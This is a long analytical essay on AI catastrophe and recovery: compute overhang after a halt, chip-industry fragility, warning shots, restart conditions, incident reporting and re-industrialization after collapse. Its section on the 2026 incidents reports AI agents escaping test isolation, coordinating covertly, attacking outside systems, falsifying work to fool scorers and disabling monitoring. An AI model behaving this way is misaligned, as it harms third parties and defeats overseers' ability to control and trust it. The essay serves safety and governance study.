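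In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) argued that restricting computation leads to a later burst of progress only if people suddenly lift or evade the restriction and developers can then catch up to where they would have been, instead of resuming at their old pace. Full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. A commenter replied that a limit on computation could push laboratories to find much more efficient methods, which would make them more capable once the limit ended. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because laboratories already have good reason to look for such methods.

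The way the halt ends therefore matters at least as much as its length. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* agrees that stopping and then removing all limits would be dangerous, but says nobody has proposed it. That is a good defense of a planned pause, but a halt after a disaster might have no plan, and it could end suddenly if one government learned that another had secretly resumed training.

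### How quickly the chip industry could recover

A damaged chip industry would limit the overhang, and the industry is easy to damage because some steps in production depend on very few companies. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. Losing any of these could stop production of the best AI chips almost everywhere.

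The factories also cope badly with interruptions, because a chip goes through hundreds of steps over several months and an unplanned stop can ruin the chips in progress. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut off power to Samsung's factory in Austin. The power came back within days, but production didn't return to normal until about the end of March. After the outage in this scenario, many factories could face similar delays at once, and some would be waiting for chemicals or spare parts from countries that also had blackouts.

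Replacing a factory takes much longer. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan. If the border strike led to a war that destroyed the Taiwanese factories, companies elsewhere would have to replace them without that help. The broken supply chain would prevent developers from training much larger models, but the chips already in data centers would keep working for years, so developers could still repeat what they had done before the disaster.

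### Restarting after months, decades or centuries

After a halt of a few months, almost everything in the table would still be there. Developers could resume the same training runs with the same staff, and the overhang would be small. The main danger is that they would understand the disaster too poorly to avoid repeating it. Investigators might need a year to work out why the agents in the outage attacked payment systems, while the company that built them could be ready to restart within weeks. Officials would have to decide whether to accept a quick fix, such as blocking the agents' access to banks, without knowing whether it dealt with the cause.

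A halt of several decades would leave time to find the cause of the disaster, but people would forget what they knew, and many of the engineers would reach retirement age. The United States lost knowledge this way with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. Production ended around 1989, and when the government needed more about a decade later, most of the experts had left and the records were poor. Engineers spent years recreating the process. They eventually discovered that the material had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had never known.

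AI safety could lose knowledge in the same way, especially if a ban left it with no new systems to study. Capabilities research would suffer too, but developers would have old weights to examine and, unless the chip industry had shrunk, much better hardware. If development suddenly restarted after thirty years, there could therefore be a large overhang and a generation of safety researchers who had never worked on a powerful model.

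If the halt lasts centuries because civilization has collapsed, there is no overhang at first. Survivors would have to regain electricity and heavy industry before they could make even simple computers, and they might lack the energy and materials to do so. The weights would probably be gone, since hard drives and memory chips fail without maintenance. The second attempt would be close to a fresh start. It could be slower and more thoughtful than the first, but the people making it might know only that their ancestors had built thinking machines and that something had gone wrong.

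Surviving fragments could also do harm. Someone who found a readable textbook on training neural networks, but nothing on how they fail, could build dangerous systems sooner. Even knowing that advanced AI is possible would speed up its redevelopment, because governments and investors would be more willing to fund early research that did not yet look promising.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

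After the pandemic, people would have an obvious humanitarian reason to restart AI development. AI could do some of the work of the doctors and engineers who had died, and help researchers prepare for the next pathogen. But this is mostly a reason to keep using existing models, whose behavior people already know fairly well. It is a reason to train more powerful models only if the existing ones can't do the job.

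It might be hard to use AI for reconstruction without speeding up the second attempt. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. A government that let companies use their best models to design power grids would have to stop them from also using those models to design better AI. Rivals that cut safety work to get ahead, as in the racing model, would add to the pressure to speed up.

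*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a more general case for speed. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people alive today, all of whom will otherwise die of something, it finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, it finds that the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

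Even though this reasoning strongly favors speed, it allows several years of careful work after a disaster, provided the work really lowers the risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay saves lives among people now alive only if it lowers $r$ by more than 0.75 percentage points. Reducing $r$ from 15% to 5% would therefore be worth a delay of about 13 years. This calculation counts lives rather than years of life, and it assumes a very optimistic view of what superintelligence could do. Someone who expected less from the technology, or who also cared about future generations, would accept a much longer delay.

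The disaster would give safety work on the second attempt a better start. Before the first attempt, researchers have to provoke small failures in tests or imagine how a powerful system might fail. After the disaster, they would have a complete record of a real failure, if the company had kept its logs and the government let outsiders see them. They could rerun the same model in isolation to check whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped it. People might also support stricter rules, although the political lessons of accidents can easily be forgotten.

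But safety researchers might draw too narrow a lesson from the outage and concentrate on agents that attack infrastructure, when the next dangerous system would be more likely to deceive its own developers. A total ban on advanced models would also make many experiments impossible, and PauseAI acknowledges that most people think some safety progress requires working with AI systems. An exception for safety research would help, as long as outsiders could check that nobody was using it to train better models.

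### Keeping safety research alive

*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes storing copies of alignment research around the world and setting up havens where researchers could continue their work after a collapse. It estimates that paper would last at least 500 years in good conditions, while compact discs might last 50. Microsoft's Project Silica, which stores data in glass, could preserve the research for more than 10,000 years, but reading the glass requires advanced technology. Paper therefore looks like the best choice for a society that has to rebuild, because people could read it without computers.

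Printing a few thousand papers and leaving copies on several continents would be cheap, so it could be worth doing even if a collapse is very unlikely. The archive should record failed approaches and explain basic ideas, because specialists' papers usually assume knowledge that survivors wouldn't have. It should leave out detailed instructions for building powerful models. Havens for researchers are a weaker idea, because the researchers would need food, security and a community willing to support them for decades, and they might make little progress without any AI to study.

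A comment on the proposal goes further and suggests that a severe shock might favor safety, because AI development needs much more money than alignment research. This could be true after a collapse, when people could still work on theory but couldn't build data centers. It is much less convincing after a short halt, because the chips would already exist and the owners of idle data centers would be eager to rent them out.

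For short disruptions, which are more likely, keeping a working team would be better than building an archive. Governments could set aside money now to pay safety researchers through a halt, and give them secure access to existing models and enough chips to run experiments. They could also require companies to store incident logs and testing tools with an independent body. Otherwise, the company that caused the disaster would control most of the evidence about it and have a strong legal reason to withhold it.

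### Agreeing in advance when to restart

Developers and governments could also decide before a disaster what conditions must be met for large training runs to resume afterward. A recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could serve as a model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on how advanced their models may become, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone.

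PauseAI takes the stricter view that nobody should resume development until people know how to build safe AI. It is hard to decide what would count as knowing this. If the standard is proof that a system can never cause harm, developers may not meet it for decades, and governments under pressure would probably abandon it all at once. Ending the pause that suddenly is the most likely way to release an overhang. A standard that developers could meet in a few years with serious effort might prevent more harm.

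For example, after the outage, an agreement might require that

- investigators have found the cause and reproduced it in isolation,
- independent testers have tried and failed to make a repaired system do the same thing,
- monitors can detect and stop runaway agents within minutes, and
- the first new models are no more capable than those from before the disaster.

The limit could then rise gradually, as Stein-Perlman recommends. If the overhang were equivalent to 15 times the old amount of computation and the limit doubled every six months, developers would take about two years to use it up. With an overhang of 225 times, they would take about four years.

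The limit has to cover better methods as well as chips. In the two-year example, methods contributed a factor of 36 to the 225-fold jump and chips a factor of only about 6, so a cap on computation alone would miss most of it. Pachocki's main measure, how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, would capture many improvements in method. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out later training, when models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. A developer could stay under the limit and still make its agents much more capable, so testers would also have to measure what the finished systems can do.

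Any such agreement would be hard to uphold after a disaster. Whichever country had the better AI would want to resume at once, and a country that had suffered less damage might prefer a long halt to catch up. Before a disaster, neither country knows which position it will be in, so both can more easily accept fair terms. The United States and China could discuss restart conditions in their new AI dialogue, while both still have advanced AI programs to protect.

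## Whether a disaster could lower later risk by serving as a warning

A warning shot is a harmful but limited event that leads people to take a larger danger more seriously. If a disaster frightened governments, they would find it easier to agree on strict conditions for restarting AI development. If it worked well enough as a warning, its indirect risk would be negative, meaning that it would lower the later risk of existential catastrophe.

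In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls the chief executive of an AI company saying privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate AI.

### The case for a useful warning

Politicians rarely make large sacrifices to prevent something that has never happened. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a visible failure makes action easier, because governments can respond to something everyone has seen instead of relying on a forecast. Pauses and compulsory oversight, which look politically impossible beforehand, might then become realistic. A failure would also give researchers tangible evidence, which Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is most useful early, while AI systems are easier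 to control and people still have time to study what went wrong.

There are also reasons to expect limited failures before a fatal one. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers replace their models often, so a model that expected to be replaced might make a clumsy early attempt to seize power. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so a model might overestimate its abilities and make an attempt that fails.

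The benefit could be large. If the risk from AI is one in ten, as Ord estimates, a warning that cut it by a fifth would lower it by two percentage points. That is far more than the risk the border strike added in the earlier calculation by making war more likely.

But the warning would have to work more often than not. In the earlier example, where the later risk rises from 10% to 15% without a lesson and falls to 7% with one, the warning must succeed in five cases out of eight just to cancel the expected harm. For it to succeed,

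1. people have to notice the event and connect it with AI,
2. investigators have to find the cause, and the people in charge have to accept it,
3. the lesson has to apply to the larger danger, and
4. the resulting action has to work and to last.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses a longer list of conditions. The event must also be sudden and surprising, come early enough, and turn people against further AI development. The essay applies these conditions to pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks, and concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response. This conclusion is convenient for an essay that favors an immediate halt to frontier AI development, but past accidents partly support it.

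### Noticing the event and finding the cause

The attention a disaster gets depends only partly on the damage it does. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security community remembers it. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attack did no physical damage, but the company shut down its pipeline, and drivers across the Southeast lined up for gasoline. About three weeks later, US regulators ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours.

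A smaller event may not serve as a warning if the people who understand it don't tell others. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it survived. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators elsewhere needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

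The official explanation can also be wrong for years. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators. Engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but an international advisory group did not shift much of the blame to the design until 1992.

Attribution would be especially hard in the pandemic scenario. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and investigators of an AI-enabled attack would also have to show that AI had made an important difference. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that the AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer to hide them. The attackers could also have split their work among several accounts and models.

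Even when the facts are clear, people can disagree about whether an event was a warning. A comment in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that one person may see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. Someone who already doubts that AI could escape human control may conclude from a contained AI failure that the controls worked.

### Whether the lesson fits the larger danger

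The hotline that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis directly addressed the danger of war by misunderstanding, but the partial test ban was valuable mainly because it reduced radioactive fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union each exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 30,000 warheads in 1962 to about 70,000 in 1986. The crisis made leaders more careful, but they kept building the weapons that had made it so dangerous.

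South Korea drew a more useful lesson from a much smaller event. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early February 2020 they approved one for COVID-19. By the end of that year, South Korea had recorded about 18 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States. Border controls and widespread mask-wearing also helped, so the new law explains only part of the difference. COVID-19 also closely resembled MERS, the disease the country had prepared for.

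An AI disaster might not closely resemble the next one. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people could survive a disaster only if a fairly weak AI caused it, because a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that left them time to stop it. If terrorists used AI to cause a pandemic, AI companies might say that the terrorists were the real problem and that the companies now had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against disease.

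This objection is serious, but it applies less to some disasters than others. Armies would mostly learn from the border strike that they should check their targets. The outage, in which agents would have done enormous damage that nobody had asked for, is much closer to the danger of losing control of more capable systems.

### Whether reform works and lasts

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is one of the best examples of a disaster that led to successful reform. Nine months after the accident, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of equipment failures. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Plant owners had a strong reason to correct one another, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all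 of them. Utilities had canceled dozens of reactors before the accident, although people often credit or blame it for ending the construction boom.

Within five months, the Chernobyl disaster led to a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors. Engineers also modified the other Soviet reactors of the same type. But the countries that depended on these reactors kept running them, and the last one at Chernobyl closed only in December 2000.

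Reforms can also fade. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA redesigned the faulty joint and reorganized its safety offices. Seventeen years later, it lost *Columbia* after managers had again become used to a known defect, this time insulating foam that broke off and hit the shuttle. Investigators found that many of the old organizational problems had returned.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, far more than all these accidents combined. It finds that governments have still done surprisingly little about measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and cleaning indoor air. Countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they put off negotiating the details of how to share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines. Three months later, the US health department began canceling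 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

Competition could prevent reform even if everyone understood the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which an AI disaster would harm the winner and the loser alike. In a simplified version, a company gains $W$ by winning and $L$ by losing, and a disaster costs it $D$ whoever causes it. If its own AI has a probability $a$ of causing a disaster and its rival's has a probability $b$, the advantage of winning is

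$$(W - aD) - (L - bD) = W - L + (b - a)D.$$

If the two systems are equally dangerous, $D$ cancels out, and learning that a disaster would be worse than expected doesn't change the incentive to race. If the company thinks its own AI is safer, the warning increases its incentive to win. For instance, if $W - L$ is 10, $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 20%, doubling $D$ from 100 to 200 raises the advantage of winning from 20 to 30.

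In the earlier racing model, by contrast, fear of failure made each team more careful. The two results are compatible, because a frightened company might spend more on safety and also try harder to finish first. Judging by the 2025 model, a warning would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making companies pay for the harm they cause.

### The AI security incidents of 2026

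The incidents of 2026 are a small, recent test of these conditions. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found a way to communicate and reach outside systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored them.

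OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents soon set up another board. OpenAI also had monitoring software that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running it on these tests.

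OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to it. This first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company disclosed that case in September, after searching 481 million transcripts.

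Finding the cause took longer. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the September assessment contradicted Anthropic's July explanation. Between the two, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two faults in the models: they seemed to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

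Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out and attack outside systems. The same model before that training, and several that Anthropic had released, didn't behave nearly as badly. This is better evidence than most accident investigations can provide, because the researchers could repeat the training and change one thing. But the tests were simulations, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

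People outside the industry disagreed about what the break-in meant. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement a public relations exercise first and an admission of fault second, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

### What the incidents caused

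Several safety measures and political proposals followed the incidents, but some would have come anyway.

| What happened | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training and expanded its monitoring | Partly, since a powerful new model was another reason |
| Anthropic added real-time monitoring and asked outside testers to follow stricter rules | Yes |
| Anthropic overhauled its training tasks and strengthened its general security | Mostly no, since both efforts were under way by April |
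| Staff at AI companies called for ways to slow development | Partly, since concern had been growing for months |
| California investigated and sued OpenAI | Yes |
| Members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence | Unclear |
| Most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast | Unclear |

OpenAI's changes were expensive, which makes them better evidence of learning than a public apology. In late August, its largest planned training run that rewards a model for completing tasks was still on hold. Staff must now pause any activity that sets off one of the most serious alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the added computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%.

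However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no single event had led to the pause. The company's problems with monitoring also continued after August. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

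The staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI's announcement. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the concern to April, when Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find security flaws. Anthropic had also called in June for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. The break-in added to the pressure for a slowdown, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". But the signatories said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

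California's response has the clearest connection to the break-in. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack. The state sued in November, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. A court order could last longer than a voluntary promise, but the case has only begun.

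The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is harder to attribute to the break-in. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, after the break-in, but people had been calling for such a ban long before then. According to Reason's November account, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. One poll can't show how many of the 64% changed their minds because of the incidents, and many may have been thinking about jobs or electricity prices.

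### Why a larger disaster might teach less

A disaster thousands of times worse than the July break-in might not teach people much more, because it could leave investigators with less evidence. The break-in left OpenAI's offices, staff and records intact, so investigators could read more than a thousand transcripts and question the people responsible. After the outage, many of the equivalent records might be on computers that had lost power or that engineers had wiped to remove the agents.

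The AI systems might also destroy evidence themselves. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents had falsified small parts to try to fool the scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead. Cotra doubts there will be another warning as clear before it is too late, because more capable agents could hide their activity better.

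A large disaster can also use up the time and money that reform needs. In a severe pandemic, officials would be looking for hospital beds and vaccines, while AI companies might be able to keep working almost normally. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that such a distraction could cause society to miss its last chance to regulate AI. Doctors would probably use AI to develop treatments, which might make the public more enthusiastic about AI. If a hostile state had caused the disaster, people would direct most of their anger at that state, and any politician who proposed slowing AI development might seem to be helping the enemy.

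The past cases don't show that societies learn much more from deadlier disasters. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly and MERS killed 38 people in South Korea, yet both led to better reforms than COVID-19 has so far. These are only a few cases, chosen because their outcomes are well known. Still, as disasters get worse, the damage to institutions can keep growing after attention has reached its limit.

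### Why the benefit would not justify allowing harm

Someone who believes a disaster would be a useful warning might be tempted to leave a dangerous system unrepaired or keep quiet about a coming attack. The simplest objection is that the victims would not have agreed to this, and no company or official has the right to sacrifice them to warn others.

The expected benefit is also a poor guide. Suppose the pandemic killed 50 million people, about 0.6% of the world's population. The warning would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to save as many present lives in expectation. Someone who also counted all future generations could conclude that a much smaller reduction justified the deaths. But they would need to know that the disaster would lower the risk at all, and the evidence for that is weak. Nor could anyone be sure of keeping an engineered pathogen or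 a military crisis to the intended size.

The calculation would also hold only if there were no safer way to teach the same lesson. A company that finds a dangerous flaw can fix it and publish the evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests studying how to set up controlled scenarios that would convince people without endangering them. If the public learned that safety advocates had let a disaster happen, people would have good reason to distrust the advocates and perhaps every rule they had proposed.

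### Incident reporting and prepared policy

Aviation shows how people can learn from near misses. In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the United States set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, which lets pilots and controllers describe mistakes and gives them some protection from penalties.

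*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) repeats the saying that aviation rules "are written in blood" and argues that AI rules should come before the harm. An AI reporting system could help by treating the misuse of a message board in May as seriously as the break-in that followed. METR has asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

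Voluntary arrangements have weaknesses. OpenAI set the scope of the July investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. Wijk and colleagues knew that treating OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wants investigators to have the same access and independence as those who examine plane crashes, and wants the law to require this if companies refuse.

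Lawsuits make the problem harder, because companies will write fewer honest reports if they expect them to become evidence against them. California's complaint against OpenAI describes the July break-in as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and it draws partly on what OpenAI has disclosed. The aviation reporting system is a reasonable compromise, because it protects people who report mistakes but not those who commit crimes or cause accidents.

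California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A better threshold would include escapes and serious escape attempts that did no harm, since these are chances to learn before harm occurs.

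Reports help little if nobody has planned how to use them. In a crisis, legislators tend to adopt whatever proposals are ready. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers, and Congress created one in 2010, after the financial crisis. Advocates of sweeping surveillance can also have a bill ready, so planning helps only if somebody prepares better alternatives.

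*Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding how to respond before panic and self-interest affect people's judgment. For AI, a government could name an investigating body now and give it the power to preserve a company's records. The government could also write down which kinds of incident would trigger an outside inspection or a temporary halt, then rehearse the procedure with the companies. In July, OpenAI had to work out many of these arrangements during its own investigation.

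## Whether a collapsed society could industrialize again

Laws and reporting systems are useful only while a government exists to run them. If an AI disaster set off other disasters until civilization collapsed, the survivors would eventually have to rebuild industry, and earlier generations would already have burned much of the fuel that is easiest to extract.

The astronomer Fred Hoyle thought that intelligent life gets only one chance to industrialize, on Earth or any other planet. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he called the development of advanced technology "a one-shot affair", arguing that humanity had used up, or soon would use up, the coal, oil and rich metal ores that any species needs for it.

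Hoyle was answering people who expected another intelligent species to take over if humanity failed. His argument applies better to that species than to human survivors. Another species might evolve millions of years from now, after erosion had scattered the remains of our cities, whereas human survivors would have steel from buildings, books, and neighbors who remembered how things worked. Hoyle's argument also depends on the coal being gone, but most of it is still in the ground.

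### What industry needs

The table lists the main requirements roughly in the order that survivors would face them. Rebuilding chip production would come much later.

| Requirement | What people have depleted | What survivors could use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus food | Some soils, and many traditional seed varieties | Manure, beans and other legumes, draft animals | Many more people have to farm |
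| High-temperature heat | Shallow coal near many old industrial towns | Charcoal and the remaining surface coal | Trees need land, and coal may be far away |
| Iron and steel | Many of the richest ores | Scrap from ruins | Cutting up and melting large pieces |
| Mechanical power | Cheap coal for wasteful early engines | Water wheels, windmills and better engines | Good sites are scarce in flat, dry regions |
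| Transport | Oil that flows from shallow wells | Ships, canals, animals and wood-burning locomotives | Heavy goods travel slowly |
| Fertilizer | Easily reached natural gas and some phosphate rock | Manure and legumes, then nitrogen from the air | Phosphorus still has to come from waste or rock |
| Electricity | Very little | Hydropower, wind and salvaged copper wire | Making reliable generators and insulation |

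Several of these substitutes have worked on a large scale. American locomotives mostly burned wood until after the Civil War. From 1905, the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro used hydroelectricity to make nitrogen fertilizer from air. But the company bought its equipment from coal-powered industries, which survivors would not have.

### Growing enough food

People can work in foundries only if others grow a surplus of food. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how far harvests would fall if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat.

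The researchers divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometers across. For each crop, they estimated how yield depends on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after adjusting for climate and soil. Their model has the form

$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected yield in a cell, each $x$ is an input or a local condition, and each $\beta$ measures its effect. The logarithm means that losses multiply. If a farm loses two inputs and each loss alone would cut the yield by 30%, it keeps 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its harvest.

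They fitted the model to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. Then they replaced today's inputs with what farmers would have after the failure. Irrigation that relies on electric or diesel pumps stops at once. For the first year, tractors run on stored diesel and farmers share out leftover fertilizer and pesticides, roughly a tenth of the normal amount. After that, farmers have no fuel or chemicals, and the only manure comes from the cattle that pull their plows.

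| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The most industrialized farmland loses the most, up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. Africa loses only about 26% on average over the two periods, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs.

The real losses would probably be larger. An earlier review of the literature estimated a 60% fall. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked suitable data on seeds and on farmers' skill with older methods, both of which would be serious problems. Most corn, for example, grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from the harvest might grow poorly. The model also predicts low yields poorly, and it implies that rice would grow better without pesticides, probably because of a flaw in the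 data.

For eight billion people, a fall of this size would mean mass starvation, since the world's food reserves last only four to seven months. It would be a much smaller obstacle for the survivors of a collapse that had already killed most of humanity. If yields fell by 60% and the population by 90%, the same fields could produce four times as much food per person. Labor would then limit production, because too few people would remain to work all that land by hand. England's history suggests that this limit would not prevent industrialization. By 1800, before tractors or artificial fertilizer, only about a third of its workers farmed, though it also imported some food.

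### How much accessible coal is left

Nearly every country that industrialized did so by burning fossil fuels, and the easiest coal to dig lies near the surface. MacAskill argues that if we burn all of that coal and civilization then collapses, the survivors may never get through the early stages of industry. A faster switch to clean energy would therefore keep coal available for a recovery, as well as limit warming. In a post about recovery, MacAskill (2022) made an exception for a world that had "used up all fossil fuels". According to SuperSummary, his book relies on the science writer Lewis Dartnell's judgment that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult".

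If society collapsed now, survivors would have plenty of fossil fuels. Parker and Mainelli (2024), in *What happens if we 'burn all the carbon'?*, estimate that burning the proven fossil fuel reserves of 2022 would release 4,777 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 120 times current annual emissions from fossil fuels.

The notes to *What We Owe the Future* give figures for the coal that matters most. In 2010, reserves that companies could reach from the surface held about 7,800 exajoules of energy. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules, roughly the energy in 37 million tonnes of good coal.) From 1800 to 1850, when Britain was the leading industrial power, the whole world used only about 44 exajoules of fossil fuel. Britain can't have used more than the world did, so the surface reserves were at least

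$$\frac{7{,}800\ \text{EJ}}{44\ \text{EJ}} \approx 177$$

times what Britain burned in those fifty years. British industrialization began before 1800, but even if we triple the 44 exajoules to allow for this, the ratio is still 59.

People have burned around 160 exajoules of coal a year since 2010. Even if every tonne had come from surface mines, more than 5,000 exajoules of surface coal would be left in 2026, over 100 times the 1800–1850 total of 44 exajoules. The world now burns that total in a little over three months.

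These figures overstate how much coal survivors could dig. A reserve is coal that a modern company can extract at a profit, often with enormous excavators that first remove many meters of rock. Nobody knows how much people could reach with picks, shovels and carts. If they could reach only 1% of the 2010 figure, they would have 78 exajoules, still more than the world used between 1800 and 1850.

The location and quality of coal matter too. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming held coal containing about 24 exajoules of energy by the book's estimate, but survivors in Portugal could make little use of it. Its coal is also unsuitable for making coke, the hard, baked coal that most blast furnaces burn.

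Repeating the whole path to modern industry would take far more energy than repeating its early stages. Between 1800 and 1980, the world used about 7,400 exajoules of fossil fuel, nearly as much energy as surface coal reserves contained in 2010. So there may be enough surface coal for one more industrialization as wasteful as the first, but probably not for two.

A society that recovered from one collapse might have to recover from another, because the first would be evidence that civilizations are fragile. In an example from MacAskill's notes, there is a 90% chance that an advanced civilization has a 1% risk of collapse per century, and a 10% chance that the risk is 40%. The overall risk is then about 5%. After one collapse, the 40% figure is much more likely to be the right one, and the risk of another collapse in the century after recovery is about 33%.

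### Industry without fossil fuels

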